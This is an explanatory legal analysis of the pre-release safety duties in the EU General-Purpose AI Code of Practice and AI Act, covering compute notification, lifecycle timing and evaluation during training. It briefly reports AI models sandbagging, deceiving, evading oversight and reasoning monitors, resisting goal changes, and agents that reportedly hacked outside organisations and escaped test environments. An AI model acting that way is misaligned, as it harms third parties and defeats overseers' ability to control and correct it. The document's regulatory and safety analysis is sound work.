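# Duties before release in the safety and security chapter of the EU code of practice for general-purpose AI

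## The code of practice and the law behind it

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary set of commitments for companies that develop large AI models and offer them in the European Union. Thirteen independent experts led the drafting, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, published it on 10 July 2025. The code is meant to help these companies comply with the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, which the European Commission's *AI Act* page describes as the first comprehensive legal framework on AI worldwide. Two of its three chapters, on transparency and copyright, are for every company with a general-purpose model. The third, on safety and security, is only for the few companies with the most advanced models, and parts of it cover what they do before a model goes on sale. Below, "the code" means this third chapter unless the context clearly refers to all three.

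### Models, systemic risk and Article 55

A general-purpose AI model can handle many kinds of task and so forms the basis for a range of downstream AI systems, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*. The model is the trained network, and a chatbot or coding assistant built on it is a system. The code applies only to models, although its signatories accept that they should take foreseeable surrounding software into account. Under the Act, a model's provider is the company that develops it, or has it developed, and places it on the market under its own name. Placing a model on the market, called "release" below, means first making it available on the EU market in the course of a commercial activity.

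The duties discussed here apply only to providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk. Article 3(65) of the Act defines systemic risk as a risk specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. The risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market, either through the model's reach or through actual or foreseeable harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, and it must be able to spread at scale along the value chain. Because capabilities are hard to measure, the Act uses training compute as a proxy. The European Commission's questions and answers on the code, last updated in July 2026, state that the law presumes high-impact capabilities in any model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations, which are elementary arithmetic steps.

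The proxy is rough, and the code's drafters have complained about it. In a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they say they wrote for about 5 to 15 providers of models such as OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They cite estimates that hundreds of models will pass the threshold within a few years, and they urged the Commission to raise it or make the presumption easier for providers to contest. This affects how strictly one reads the text, because duties that seem reasonable for a handful of very large laboratories may look heavy for companies that pass the threshold later.

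Article 55(1) sets out what the provider of such a model must do, in four points:

- (a) evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make it misbehave;
- (b) assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at EU level, and their sources, whether they arise from the model's development, its release or its use;
- (c) track, document and report serious incidents and possible corrective measures to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, and where appropriate to national authorities;
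- (d) ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure.

The word "development" appears in point (b) of the statute, alongside release and use. A company that objects to any duty before release is therefore objecting to the law as well as to the voluntary code.

These obligations have applied since 2 August 2025. Providers of models already on the market by that date have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Commission could not enforce the obligations with fines until 2 August 2026.

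### Who wrote the code, and what a signature does

The AI Office appointed the thirteen experts and began the process in July 2024. The European Commission counted more than 1,400 participants from industry, academia, civil society, rightsholders and member states over three rounds of consultation. Nine of the experts signed the safety chapter as its chairs and vice-chairs, including Matthias Samwald, Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake, who each chaired a working group.

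Digital Policy Alert records that on 1 August 2025 the Commission and the AI Board, where the member states sit, found the code an adequate tool for showing compliance with the Act. That finding gives the code its practical value, but following the code does not settle whether a provider complies. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, aims to guide providers in demonstrating compliance but states that adherence "does not constitute conclusive evidence" of it. Under Article 55(2), a provider that follows a European harmonised standard is legally presumed to comply, to the extent that the standard covers the obligation. A signatory of the code gets no such presumption, but it has a good argument that it complies and can expect more favourable treatment from its supervisor.

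The European Commission's answers to companies thinking of signing the code show how much more favourably it will treat signatories. For them, the Commission will focus its enforcement on whether they follow the code. Other providers must show compliance by other adequate means and report their measures to the AI Office. The Commission expects them to explain why those measures suffice, for instance with a gap analysis against the code, and they may face more requests for information and for access to their models. The code therefore also informs the Commission's assessment of any alternative a non-signatory proposes, as GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* points out.

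Every provider of a model with systemic risk must meet the four duties of Article 55(1), whether or not it signs the code, but it can choose how to meet them. A signatory may leave out a chapter, though it then loses the code's benefits for that part. It may also withdraw its signature at any time. The AI Office is to review the code at least every two years and will invite signatories to sign any new version.

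### Who has signed

As of September 2026, the European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 signatories. Six are large US companies: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and IBM. Mistral AI and Aleph Alpha are the best-known European developers on the list. The other thirteen are Cohere, Black Forest Labs, ServiceNow, WRITER, Bria AI, AI Studio Delta, Almawave, Domyn, Dweve, Fastweb, LINAGORA, Pleias and Open Hippo. xAI is listed separately because it signed only the safety and security chapter, so it must show by other means that it meets the Act's rules on transparency and copyright.

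Kroet (2025) reported that about 26 companies were among the first to sign the code in August 2025, and the list of signatories has since become shorter. Its length is a poor measure of the safety chapter's reach, because the chapter is optional for a company that neither has a model with systemic risk nor intends to build one, and many of the smaller firms probably have no such model.

Meta is the main company that refused to sign the code. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, reported that Meta had declined while OpenAI, Google, xAI and Anthropic had signed, and that the US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to join. Meta said it refused because the code goes beyond the Act. The large Chinese developers have not signed either. The wiki article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed Alibaba,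 Baidu and DeepSeek as non-signatories in January 2026, and none of them was on the Commission's list in September. All these companies are bound by the much shorter text of Article 55, and everything in the code about training and internal use is at most a benchmark for them.

### The ten commitments

The chapter has ten commitments, each with more detailed "measures" under it. The table marks where the wording of a commitment or its measures mentions the model's development, where it mentions the model's use, and where a duty depends on release. It does not cover the appendices. "Via lifecycle" means that the text covers "the entire model lifecycle" without mentioning development by name. Signatories recognise in recital (a), one of the introductory statements of principle, that the lifecycle includes development before release.

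| Commitment | Development | Use | Tied to release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Safety and security Framework (the company-wide document on how it manages systemic risk) | Yes | Yes | Partly: Framework final at least two weeks before release; full risk assessment at least before release |
| 2. Identifying risks | No | No | Only as a step of the full assessment |
| 3. Analysing risks | No | Only in monitoring after release | As a step of the full assessment; monitoring starts at release |
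| 4. Deciding whether risks are acceptable | Yes | Yes | No: the decision covers development, release and use |
| 5. Safety mitigations | Via lifecycle | No | No |
| 6. Security mitigations | Via lifecycle | No | No: they run until the company publishes or deletes the model's parameters |
| 7. Model Report to the AI Office | Yes | Yes | Yes: due by release, with a possible short delay |
| 8. Allocating responsibility | Only as a line of business | No | No |
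| 9. Reporting serious incidents | Via lifecycle | No | No |
| 10. Documentation and publication | No | No | Partly: ten-year retention counts from release |

Only Commitments 1, 4 and 7 explicitly mention development and use. Commitment 4 has the strongest wording, since signatories promise to proceed with development, release or use only if they have found the systemic risks acceptable. But the heaviest procedural duties, the full assessment and the Model Report, must be completed by release. Before then, signatories have continuous duties whose content depends a good deal on their own judgement of what is "appropriate", a word used throughout the chapter.

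The glossary defines "use" broadly, as use of the model "by the Signatory or other actors", which includes use by a company's own staff. "Model" also generally covers all the versions that together make up the risk, including the most advanced ones and those with few or no safeguards. On their face, these definitions fit internal use of a powerful, unfinished model very well.

### How to read the text

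Samwald and colleagues open the glossary with a rule of precedence. Where Article 3 of the Act defines a term, that definition prevails over any competing reading that the chapter might suggest. The rule matters here because the Act's definitions of "provider" and "general-purpose AI model" both refer to placing a model on the market. A provider, as noted above, is someone who does so. Article 3(63), which defines a general-purpose AI model, excepts models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market. Since the glossary defines "model" as a general-purpose AI model with systemic risk, that exception also applies to the glossary's term.

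Recital (i), by contrast, favours a reading in which the duties start before release. In it, the signatories recognise that all commitments "shall be interpreted in light of the objective to assess and mitigate systemic risks", and that the pace of AI development makes this purposive reading particularly important. Purposive interpretation means preferring the reading that achieves a provision's purpose. If a dangerous capability can do harm before release, a reading that starts the duties at release serves that purpose badly.

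Under the same recital, the chapter is to be read in accordance with AI Office guidance on the Act. The Commission issued guidelines on the key concepts alongside the code, and these strongly affect when the duties begin. Guidance can still turn out to be legally wrong. The European Commission (2024) itself noted in its questions and answers on general-purpose models that only EU courts can interpret the Act.

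The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a study of commitment 8, interprets the code much as a lawyer would interpret a statute. It starts with the ordinary meaning of the words, then considers the surrounding text and related law, and then the purpose. It also considers proportionality and *effet utile*, the principle that a rule should be read so as to have practical effect. Purpose can therefore settle what an unclear commitment means. It probably cannot broaden a definition fixed by the Act, particularly as the Commission insists that the code neither creates new obligations nor extends existing ones.

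### Two open questions

For a model that its developer later releases, Article 55(1)(b) leaves almost no doubt that some duties concern development, but when they start is disputed. The Commission counts the lifecycle from the start of the large pre-training run, the main run that builds a model's general capabilities, so it is somewhat unclear whether the duties cover the smaller experiments before it. It is also uncertain how much a company must do between the start of that run and release.

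The other question is whether the code covers a model or model version that never reaches the market, and the company's internal use of it. Here the precedence rule and the purposive rule may well give different answers. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, argues that models never released publicly may still fall under the Act and that companies cannot assume otherwise. The question became practical in October 2026, when Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had hacked outside organisations, and that it was uncertain whether the Act covers models that escape a testing environment. Lawyers disagree on this point, according to Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*. By late November the Commission had asked both companies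 for more details, including the number of incidents and how each company had changed its risk assessment and security in response, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

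## When the duties begin

Several duties in the code apply throughout "the entire model lifecycle", but the code does not define when a lifecycle starts. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) define the start. They appeared on 18 July 2025, eight days after the code. The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

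### The start of the large pre-training run

The word "lifecycle" comes from two recitals of the Act. Under recital 114, providers of models with systemic risk should continuously assess and mitigate the risks and take appropriate measures along the model's entire lifecycle. Recital 115 adds that they should provide cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure, "if appropriate, along the entire model lifecycle". Neither recital specifies when the lifecycle begins. In paragraph 23 of its guidelines, the Commission considers it to begin "at the start of the large pre-training run". Pre-training is the stage in which a model learns from a very large body of text or other data, before its developer refines the model.

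Footnote 5 defines the large run as the foundational training run, which uses a large amount of data to build the model's general capabilities. Smaller experimental runs may come before it, and fine-tuning or other post-training may follow. The lifecycle therefore includes the post-training but not the earlier experiments. On the Commission's account, a developer might spend months on trial runs to choose an architecture or a mix of data before its duty to assess systemic risk begins.

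The footnote has no number for "large", so it is unclear whether a very large trial run counts. A company that plans a run of 10^27 operations might first spend 2 × 10^25 on a trial, twice the compute at which the law presumes systemic risk. If the trial uses a broad dataset and yields a generally capable network, it arguably fits the definition of a large pre-training run and starts its own lifecycle. The company could answer that the trial is an experiment, and much smaller than the run it prepares for. The guidelines don't settle this, but they are clearer about how to count the compute. If the company starts the main run from the trial's parameters, it must add the trial's compute to the model's total, but it need not count exploratory work that only informed its researchers.

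The July text was still a draft, which the Commission was to adopt formally after translation, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* (2025). The adopted version is C(2025) 7719. *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2026), a legal commentary, quotes a phrase on internal use from the adopted version that matches the July wording. Paragraph numbers here follow the July text.

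### One provider, one model

The Commission considers anything a provider does to its model after the large training run, before or after release, to be part of the same model's lifecycle. This includes work that others do on the provider's behalf. The Commission takes this view because developers distil models (train one on another's outputs), quantise them (store the parameters with less precision) and merge the parameters of several into one, which makes it hard to tell where one model ends and the next begins.

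In April 2025, the AI Office's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines* proposed the same starting point and the same definition of the large run, but under it a provider could create a new model by modifying its own. For the systemic-risk duties, the AI Office presumed that a modification created a "distinct model" if it used more than a third of 10^25 operations, roughly 3 × 10^24. *EU Commission* (2025), a comparison by the law firm Orrick, confirms that the July text keeps a compute threshold only for other companies that modify the model. That threshold is now normally a third of the original model's compute.

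Suppose a company pre-trains a model with 3.6 × 10^25 operations and then uses another 5 × 10^24 for reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from scores on its attempts at tasks. Under the April draft, the reinforcement learning would probably have produced a distinct model that needed its own risk assessment. Since July, it has counted as further development of the same model. The Commission also now requires continuous assessment of each model (paragraph 24), whereas the AI Office had asked for an assessment at "appropriate milestones". Continuous assessment may combine ongoing measures with more thorough ones at regular intervals and before key decisions.

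The rule can also postpone duties. The Commission notes in paragraph 109 that the 2027 deadline for models already on the market "covers such models throughout their entire lifecycle". A company that keeps training a base model from before August 2025 could argue that every update gets the later deadline. Under the April draft, a large enough update would have counted as a new model and lost the extra time.

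### The notification clock

The earliest duty with a date can fall due before the lifecycle has started. Under Article 52(1), a provider must notify the Commission without delay, and within two weeks at most, once its model meets the compute threshold "or it becomes known that it will be met". A provider can know this in advance because training takes considerable planning and companies allocate the compute up front (recital 112). In paragraph 31, the Commission therefore asks providers to estimate the total before they start the large pre-training run. If the estimate is above 10^25, the provider must notify the Commission. Otherwise, it must keep track of its actual and expected compute and notify the Commission if the forecast changes.

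When the obligations took effect on 2 August 2025, the Commission expected companies to notify it within two weeks about every model with systemic risk that they had trained, were training or were planning to train "with a view to placing the model on the market". The quoted phrase ties this early duty to an intention to release the model.

The notice gives the estimate to two significant figures and explains how the company arrived at it, including any approximations. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, companies send the notice through EU SEND, a secure platform they also use for the code's Framework and Model Reports. The estimate may be off by up to 30%, in the company's best judgement, and the company must document its assumptions.

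A provider should count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, including pre-training, fine-tuning and the generation of non-public synthetic data. If it generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, it must count the compute for all 100. It may leave out evaluations, failed experiments, auxiliary models such as those that score outputs in reinforcement learning, and the training of a parent model from which it distils. The last exclusion is generous, since distillation can pass on much of the parent's capabilities.

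The code also requires signatories to confirm their Frameworks no later than four weeks after notifying the Commission or two weeks before release, whichever comes first.

Take a company that plans a model with 4 × 10^11 parameters and a training set of 1.5 × 10^13 tokens, the word fragments into which developers split text. For large models of the standard "dense" type, which use all their parameters on every token, the Commission accepts a simple approximation:

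compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens = 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 operations

The factor of six counts about two operations per parameter to process a token and about four to work out how to adjust the parameters afterwards. Even if the true total were 30% lower, it would be about 2.5 × 10^25, so there is no doubt that the company must notify. The company could check the figure against its hardware by multiplying the number of chips by the running time, each chip's peak speed and the share of that speed achieved. With the Commission's illustrative values for an Nvidia H100 chip (989 trillion operations per second at 50% utilisation), the run would need about 8,400 chips for 100 days.

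In the timetable below, the company fixes its plans on 1 March 2027. The start of the run, its length of 100 days at a steady pace, and the release date are assumptions.

| Date in 2027 | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 March | The company fixes its plans and knows that the model will pass 10^25 |
| 15 March | Last day to notify the Commission |
| 1 April | The large pre-training run starts, and with it the lifecycle |
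| 12 April | Last day to confirm the Framework, if the company notified on 15 March |
| 28 April | The run passes 10^25, after about 28% of its compute |
| 10 July | The run ends and post-training begins |
| 1 October | Planned release |

A company that notifies early also brings its Framework deadline forward. If it gave notice on 3 March, it would have to confirm its Framework by 31 March. The two-week limit before release falls on 17 September in this example, so it has no effect. It would matter for a company that unexpectedly passed the threshold late in post-training. If that company learned of this on 1 March and wanted to release on 5 April, it would have to confirm its Framework by 22 March.

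### Before the run passes 10^25 operations

For most of April, the company in the example has notified the Commission and started the model's lifecycle, but the model is still below the threshold. It is unclear whether Article 55 already binds the company, because the guidelines support both answers.

Paragraph 27 supports the later date, because the Commission treats a model there as having systemic risk "from the moment" it meets one of the legal conditions, and the provider must comply only from then. Paragraph 41 is consistent with this. It allows a provider to argue in its notice that the model does not deserve the classification, but if the Commission rejects the argument, the duties apply from the moment the model meets the condition. In its published answers to common questions, the Commission says that moment is when the model meets the compute threshold. The statute also supports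 this reading, since Article 51(2) refers to computation "used" for training, and planned computation has not yet been used.

Paragraphs 23 and 24 favour the earlier date. If the lifecycle begins with the run, and the provider must assess and mitigate risk throughout the lifecycle, there should be no four-week gap at the start. It would also be a little odd to require a notice in March if nothing else were due until the end of April, although the AI Office may want time to prepare.

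The later date seems the better reading of the Act, but the earlier one is closer to what the Commission probably wants. A partial compromise is that the duties start at the threshold, but the first assessment must cover everything since the start of the training run. The choice makes little difference to a signatory, because its Framework is due 16 days before the model reaches the threshold and must already specify when the company will run evaluations during training.

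The larger the training run, the smaller the share of it the gap covers. A model that needs 1.2 × 10^25 operations in total reaches the threshold after 83% of its training, and one that needs 10^27 reaches it after 1%. The question therefore matters most to companies just above the threshold and hardly at all to the largest developers. Because compute is only a proxy for capabilities, an unusually efficient model could in principle meet the legal condition before 10^25 operations, though this would be hard to establish during training.

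A provider that contests the classification keeps its duties until it learns that the Commission has accepted its arguments. Because the model may not exist yet, the provider can rely on forecast benchmark scores, but not on planned safeguards, since the Commission considers that a model that needs safeguards still poses the risk. Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice* notes that this procedure is one of the additions since April.

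### The exclusion for research and development

The main legal objection to this is based on Article 2(8), which excludes research, testing and development of AI systems or models from the Act's scope until they are "placed on the market or put into service". Training a model seems to count as development, so if the exclusion means what it seems to mean, the Commission has the lifecycle starting in a period to which the Act does not apply.

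Other provisions support the objection. Article 2(1)(a) applies the Act to providers "placing on the market general-purpose AI models". Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that a recent reform did not change this wording. (The reform, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, has been in force since 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*.) Article 3(63) makes an exception for research and prototyping, and under recital 97 the obligations on providers should apply "once" the models are on the market.

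Article 55(1)(b), which refers to risks that may stem from development, and recitals 114 and 115 support the other side, but less strongly than they first appear to. A recital can help to interpret a provision but cannot override it, and Pistillo cites a line of the Court's judgments on this point. So the two lifecycle recitals cannot defeat Article 2(8) by themselves. Article 55(1)(b) is an operative provision, but it describes where the risks come from, not when the provider must assess them. A company could wait until the week before release to assess all the risks that arose during development and still claim to have followed the wording.

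Article 52(1) is a better argument for duties during training. It is also an operative provision, and it requires notice when a provider learns that its model *will* meet the threshold, which for most models happens before or during the large run. If Article 2(8) suspended every duty until release, that phrase would cover almost nothing, only models already on the market that later cross the threshold through further training. Courts are reluctant to read a provision in a way that makes part of it pointless, so the broadest version of the objection probably fails.

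One way to reconcile the provisions is to read them as enforceable only once the model is released, when the company must show that it assessed and mitigated the risks during training. Recitals 25 and 97 give this reading some support, since both preserve the obligation to comply with the Act when a model reaches the market after the excluded research. The reading respects Article 2(8) and still gives companies a strong reason to start early, because nobody can go back later and evaluate a half-trained model. The early notice is again the weak point of this reading.

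The Commission's practice suggests that the duties apply during training to any model the company intends to release. On this view, Article 2(8) protects research in general, but the special rules for models with systemic risk override it. This reading explains Article 52(1) and the phrase "with a view to placing the model on the market". But a company that intends to release a model and has not yet done so does not clearly meet the Act's definition of a provider. Intentions are also hard to prove, and a company may not have decided whether to release the model.

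Pistillo argues that Article 2(8) describes the period before any deployment, including deployment inside the company, and is not really an exception. It would therefore agree with Article 2(1), under which the Act applies once a provider puts a system into service. The exclusion would then end when the company's staff start using a system built on the model, which may be months before the public can. Whether internal use counts as putting into service is also disputed.

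Pistillo divides the usual development cycle into experimentation and planning, pre-training, and post-training, and thinks the exclusion in Article 2(8) could cover all of these stages or only some. His conclusion gives only experimentation and planning as examples. If the exclusion stopped there, it would match footnote 5 of the guidelines quite closely, and the conflict with the Commission's lifecycle would mostly disappear. If it also covered pre-training, the Commission's starting point would be legally wrong for any model not yet in use. Pistillo also separates the question of internal deployment from the duties that apply before release to models the Act already covers. He gives Article 55 and the code's recital (a) as examples of those duties, so he evidently does not think Article 2(8) removes them all.

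### If the company cancels the release

For a model that reaches the market, these readings differ less than the argument suggests, because a prudent company would need records from the whole run under nearly all of them. They differ mainly in whether the AI Office could insist on anything in, say, June. The readings differ more when a release is cancelled. Suppose the company in the example cancels on 1 September 2027, a month before the planned date.

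| Reading | When the duties start | After the cancellation |
|---|---|---|
| Article 2(8) suspends everything until release | 1 October | No duty ever existed, and even the notice in March was optional |
| Release makes the company answerable for the earlier period | 1 October, looking back to April | No duty under Article 55 ever takes effect |
| The duties bind if the company intends to release | 1 April, or 28 April at the threshold | The duties held until 1 September; whether the company is still liable for earlier breaches is uncertain |
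| The exclusion ends with the first deployment, internal or external (Pistillo) | When staff begin to use a system with the model in it, and perhaps earlier | The duties continue if staff use the model; if they never did, it probably stays outside the Act |

The uncertainty in the third row comes from the definition of a provider. A company that has released nothing could claim that it was never a provider, and that the Commission therefore cannot fine anyone for what happened in May.

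Under the first three readings, if a company cancels a release because its tests found a dangerous capability, its legal duties would lapse or never arise. Yet it would still hold the parameters, which someone could steal or an employee could misuse. Pistillo's reading avoids this problem only if the company has put the model to use. The code does somewhat better on paper, since a signatory promises to maintain its security measures until it publishes or deletes the parameters. But the code's glossary uses the Act's definition of a model, so a signatory could argue that the promise does not bind it.

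The one-model rule limits how often a company can raise this objection. A company places a model on the market only once, when it first makes it available. After that, further training of the same model no longer takes place before release under Article 2(8), so the exclusion should no longer apply to it. A company that builds a series of products on one pre-training run can therefore use the objection for the first of them at most. It is less clear what follows for versions that stay inside the company.

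### Meta's objection

PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* reported that Meta refused to sign because it believed the code goes beyond the Act. For the duties on timing, Meta is partly right. Article 55 does not mention a Framework, and the limits of four weeks after notification and two weeks before release appear only in the code.

The Commission replies that the code creates no new obligations. That answers the charge that the code is unlawful, because a voluntary document can be more detailed than the statute behind it. It is less convincing on how freely companies can choose whether to sign, because those that don't can expect the gap analysis and extra requests for information.

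Meta's complaint is much weaker against the idea of duties before release. Article 52 requires the early notice, Article 55 refers to development, and the start of the lifecycle comes from the guidelines, which interpret the Act for signatories and non-signatories alike. To overturn that starting point, a company would have to persuade the Court of Justice that the Commission has misread Article 2(8), and refusing to sign the code would not help. If Meta trained the model in the example, it would have to notify the Commission by 15 March like anyone else. It would have no Framework to confirm by 12 April, but it would have to report to the AI Office how it intended to comply with the Act instead.

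## Risk assessment during training

Measure 1.2 of the code sets out two levels of risk assessment. Signatories run quick tests throughout the model's lifecycle, at points they choose, and carry out a full assessment at a few other points, chiefly before release. A model in training therefore gets mostly quick tests, and how much these reveal depends largely on what the signatory has written in its own Framework.

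### Trigger points and the full assessment

The code calls the quick tests "lighter-touch model evaluations" and gives automated tests as an example. The company runs them at trigger points, which it can define by time, training compute, development stage, user access, inference compute (the compute a model uses to produce answers) or affordances, such as the tools the model can use. It may combine these or choose others. It must describe and justify its choice of trigger points in the Framework, and the AI Office receives an unredacted copy of the Framework within five business days of its confirmation.

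The code sets no minimum number of trigger points and no maximum gap between them. Still, a company that set just one, at the end of pre-training, would find that hard to defend, because it must assess risk "continuously" and at "appropriate" points. Samwald and colleagues define "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for the purpose of assessing or mitigating systemic risk. A schedule that would predictably miss a large jump in capabilities probably fails that test, but the AI Office would have to make that case separately for each company.

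The full assessment has four steps. The company identifies the systemic risks, analyses each one and decides whether they are acceptable. If they aren't, it adds safeguards and starts again. It doesn't have to repeat parts of earlier assessments that are still appropriate. A description written in April of how an attacker might misuse the model may well still be accurate in September, but test scores from a half-trained model will be out of date by then.

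A company must complete this process at least before it places the model on the market. It must also do so in two situations connected with the Model Report:

- It has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the report's case for accepting the risks. Examples are further post-training that changes the model's capabilities, access to new tools, and a serious incident or near miss.
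- The model is among the company's most capable on the market and its six-monthly update is due. The company can skip the update if, for instance, it will release a more capable model within a month.

The list does not include the start of training or the start of internal use. Both situations on it require an existing Model Report, which a new model doesn't normally have until its release. A company could therefore train a model for 100 days, let its staff use it for months and carry out the first full assessment shortly before release, as long as the lighter tests gave no reason for an earlier one. The Commission's guidelines give some support for doing more, since they provide for more thorough assessment before key decisions in the lifecycle. Giving staff a powerful new model is plausibly a key decision, but the guidelines do not list these decisions.

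The rules are somewhat stricter once a model is on the market. The Commission treats later training by the same company as part of the same model's lifecycle, so a much stronger version could undermine the existing Model Report even before that version is released. The company would then have to complete a full assessment within a reasonable time, and before release if it makes the new version available. As a result, the first training run of an entirely new model has the fewest fixed checks, even though the jump in capabilities may be largest there.

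The results of any lighter test may require the company to broaden or deepen its assessment or to carry out the full process. The code sets no score that triggers the full process. After a worrying result on hacking tasks, for example, a company might repeat only those tasks with better tools and more time. It can limit its own discretion by writing a trigger score into its Framework, which it has promised to implement.

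OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), released on 28 May, describes a similar progression. OpenAI first runs evaluations that are easy to repeat at scale, having decided beforehand which scores may indicate that a model has reached a new level of risk. It then considers further evidence, such as attacks by human experts and expensive evaluations by third parties. But the framework places this sequence before deployment and does not tie it to particular moments in training.

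### What a lighter test may leave out

Appendix 3 of the code contains the quality standards for evaluations, and it applies only to those in a full assessment. At a trigger point, a company may leave out all of the following:

- scientific rigour, meaning that results are accurate in the test setting, carry over to real use and are reproducible;
- state-of-the-art elicitation, which is technical work to bring out everything the model can do, for instance through fine-tuning, better prompts or extra tools;
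- tests of whether the safeguards work, including when someone tries to get round them;
- qualified staff with enough time, compute and access, including access to the version with the fewest safeguards;
- independent outside evaluators.

Elicitation must at least match what the relevant attackers could achieve and the tools the model will have in its expected use. It must also minimise the risk of sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms. Suitable qualifications for evaluators include a relevant PhD or three years of directly relevant work. Outside evaluators are required unless the model is at least as safe as a suitable reference model, or the company searched early and found nobody qualified. A model that outscores every predecessor will usually not qualify for the first exception.

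The best argument for the exemption is the time that evaluations would otherwise take. Appendix 3 treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, which is four weeks, or more than a quarter of a 100-day training run. A company that had to meet that standard at every trigger point would often still be working on one evaluation when the next came due. An automated test, by contrast, can run on a saved copy of the parameters while training continues.

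The lack of elicitation is probably the most serious weakness. Partway through pre-training, a model has learned to continue text but may not follow instructions reliably, so a quick test can understate what it could do after a little fine-tuning. OpenAI treats even a proper one-time elicitation as a lower bound on what a model may later do. A high score on a lighter test is therefore good evidence that a model has a capability, but a low score is weak evidence that it doesn't. A sensible company would set its alert threshold well below the level of capability that concerns it.

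The exemption doesn't cover record-keeping. Measure 10.1 requires a signatory to keep a detailed description of its evaluations under the chapter and their results, and to provide it if the AI Office asks. This seems to include lighter tests, so a signatory that relied on poor ones would have a record of them.

### The risks and the forecasts

Every signatory must assess four risks:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents;
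- loss of control, in which humans can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model;
- large-scale, sophisticated cyber-attacks;
- harmful manipulation of large populations or of high-stakes decision-makers.

It must also look for others, for example among risks to public health and fundamental rights.

Of the four risks, loss of control matters most during training, because it does not depend on anyone outside the company having the model. Most of the danger from the other three comes from outsiders, who would need the model to be released or stolen. The possible causes of loss of control mentioned in the code include deception, self-replication, resistance to changes in the model's goals, and "autonomously creating or improving AI models or AI systems".

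The code lists automating AI research among 14 capabilities that may be sources of systemic risk, separately from the four risks themselves. The same list includes evading human oversight and recognising an evaluation. A signatory must take these sources into account, but it does not have to define a separate risk level for automated research. If a model greatly speeds up a laboratory's work while staff remain firmly in charge, the company could argue that none of the four risks has increased. That argument would be weaker if the model's main work were designing its own successor.

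OpenAI has three risk tiers for loss of control. At the second, a model does complex, sustained work about as well as an expert and can reliably evade detection, even when someone monitors its written reasoning. OpenAI calls these tiers exploratory, apart from the parts about self-improvement, so its methods are still immature for the risk that matters most before release. For manipulation, it describes no tiers and prefers monitoring after deployment.

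The company's forecasts affect how closely it should watch a training run. For each risk with tiers, Measure 1.1 requires the company to estimate in its Framework when it will have a model above the highest tier its existing models have reached. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and can draw on forecasts shared with other companies. The company must also give its reasons, assumptions and uncertainties. If it expects its next model to reach a new tier, widely spaced trigger points are much harder to justify. A risk without tiers needs no forecast, but the code allows a company to omit tiers only for risks outside the main four.

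### What the drafts required

Earlier drafts were more specific about training. The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (December 2024) and *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (March 2025) each had a separate commitment on assessing risk along the lifecycle. The final code puts most of this in Measure 1.2, as part of implementing the Framework.

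| | Second draft | Third draft | Final code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | Assessment before the final training run at the latest, with evaluators ready | Assessment begins when the company plans the model, or at the latest four weeks after it notifies the AI Office | No assessment at a fixed moment; Framework due within four weeks of notification |
| During training | Milestones set in advance, for example at every two- to four-fold rise in effective compute | Milestones set and documented before training, with the same figures as an example | Trigger points that the company justifies in its Framework; no figures |
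| Looking ahead | More evidence if the model is approaching a high tier | At each milestone, check whether the model may reach a tier without adequate safeguards before the next one | No separate check at trigger points |
| Before internal deployment | Assessment required | Wider access to the model is one possible milestone | User access is one possible trigger point |
| Forecasts | Every tier not yet reached, with intermediate milestones | Every capability-based tier not yet reached by a released model | Only when the company will pass its highest tier so far |

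Effective compute, which appears in both drafts, is training compute adjusted for better methods. If a new method needs half as much compute to reach the same capabilities, each operation using that method counts double.

The biggest loss between drafts was the assessment before internal deployment. The second draft required a company to assess a model before its own staff began to use it, with a focus on evaluations and safeguards, and to repeat the assessment at least every six months during use. The third draft dropped this separate rule and kept wider access only as an example of a milestone. The final code lists "user access" among its examples of trigger points, so a company can leave it out and define its trigger points by compute alone.

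The drafts were also stricter than the final code about the quality of tests during training. Both allowed less rigorous evaluations for preliminary and exploratory research, but the second draft required state-of-the-art evaluations at least at the stages in its lifecycle commitment, including the training milestones. The final code exempts every test at a trigger point from Appendix 3.

The third draft was weaker than the second in some respects, but it added duties during training. Companies could define milestones by measurements such as training loss, which is the model's error on its training data. The draft required them to look ahead at each milestone and to have procedures for spotting changes in risk that would justify pausing development. The final code has neither requirement at its trigger points, though a company must still act when it can foresee that a risk will soon be unacceptable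 (Measure 4.2).

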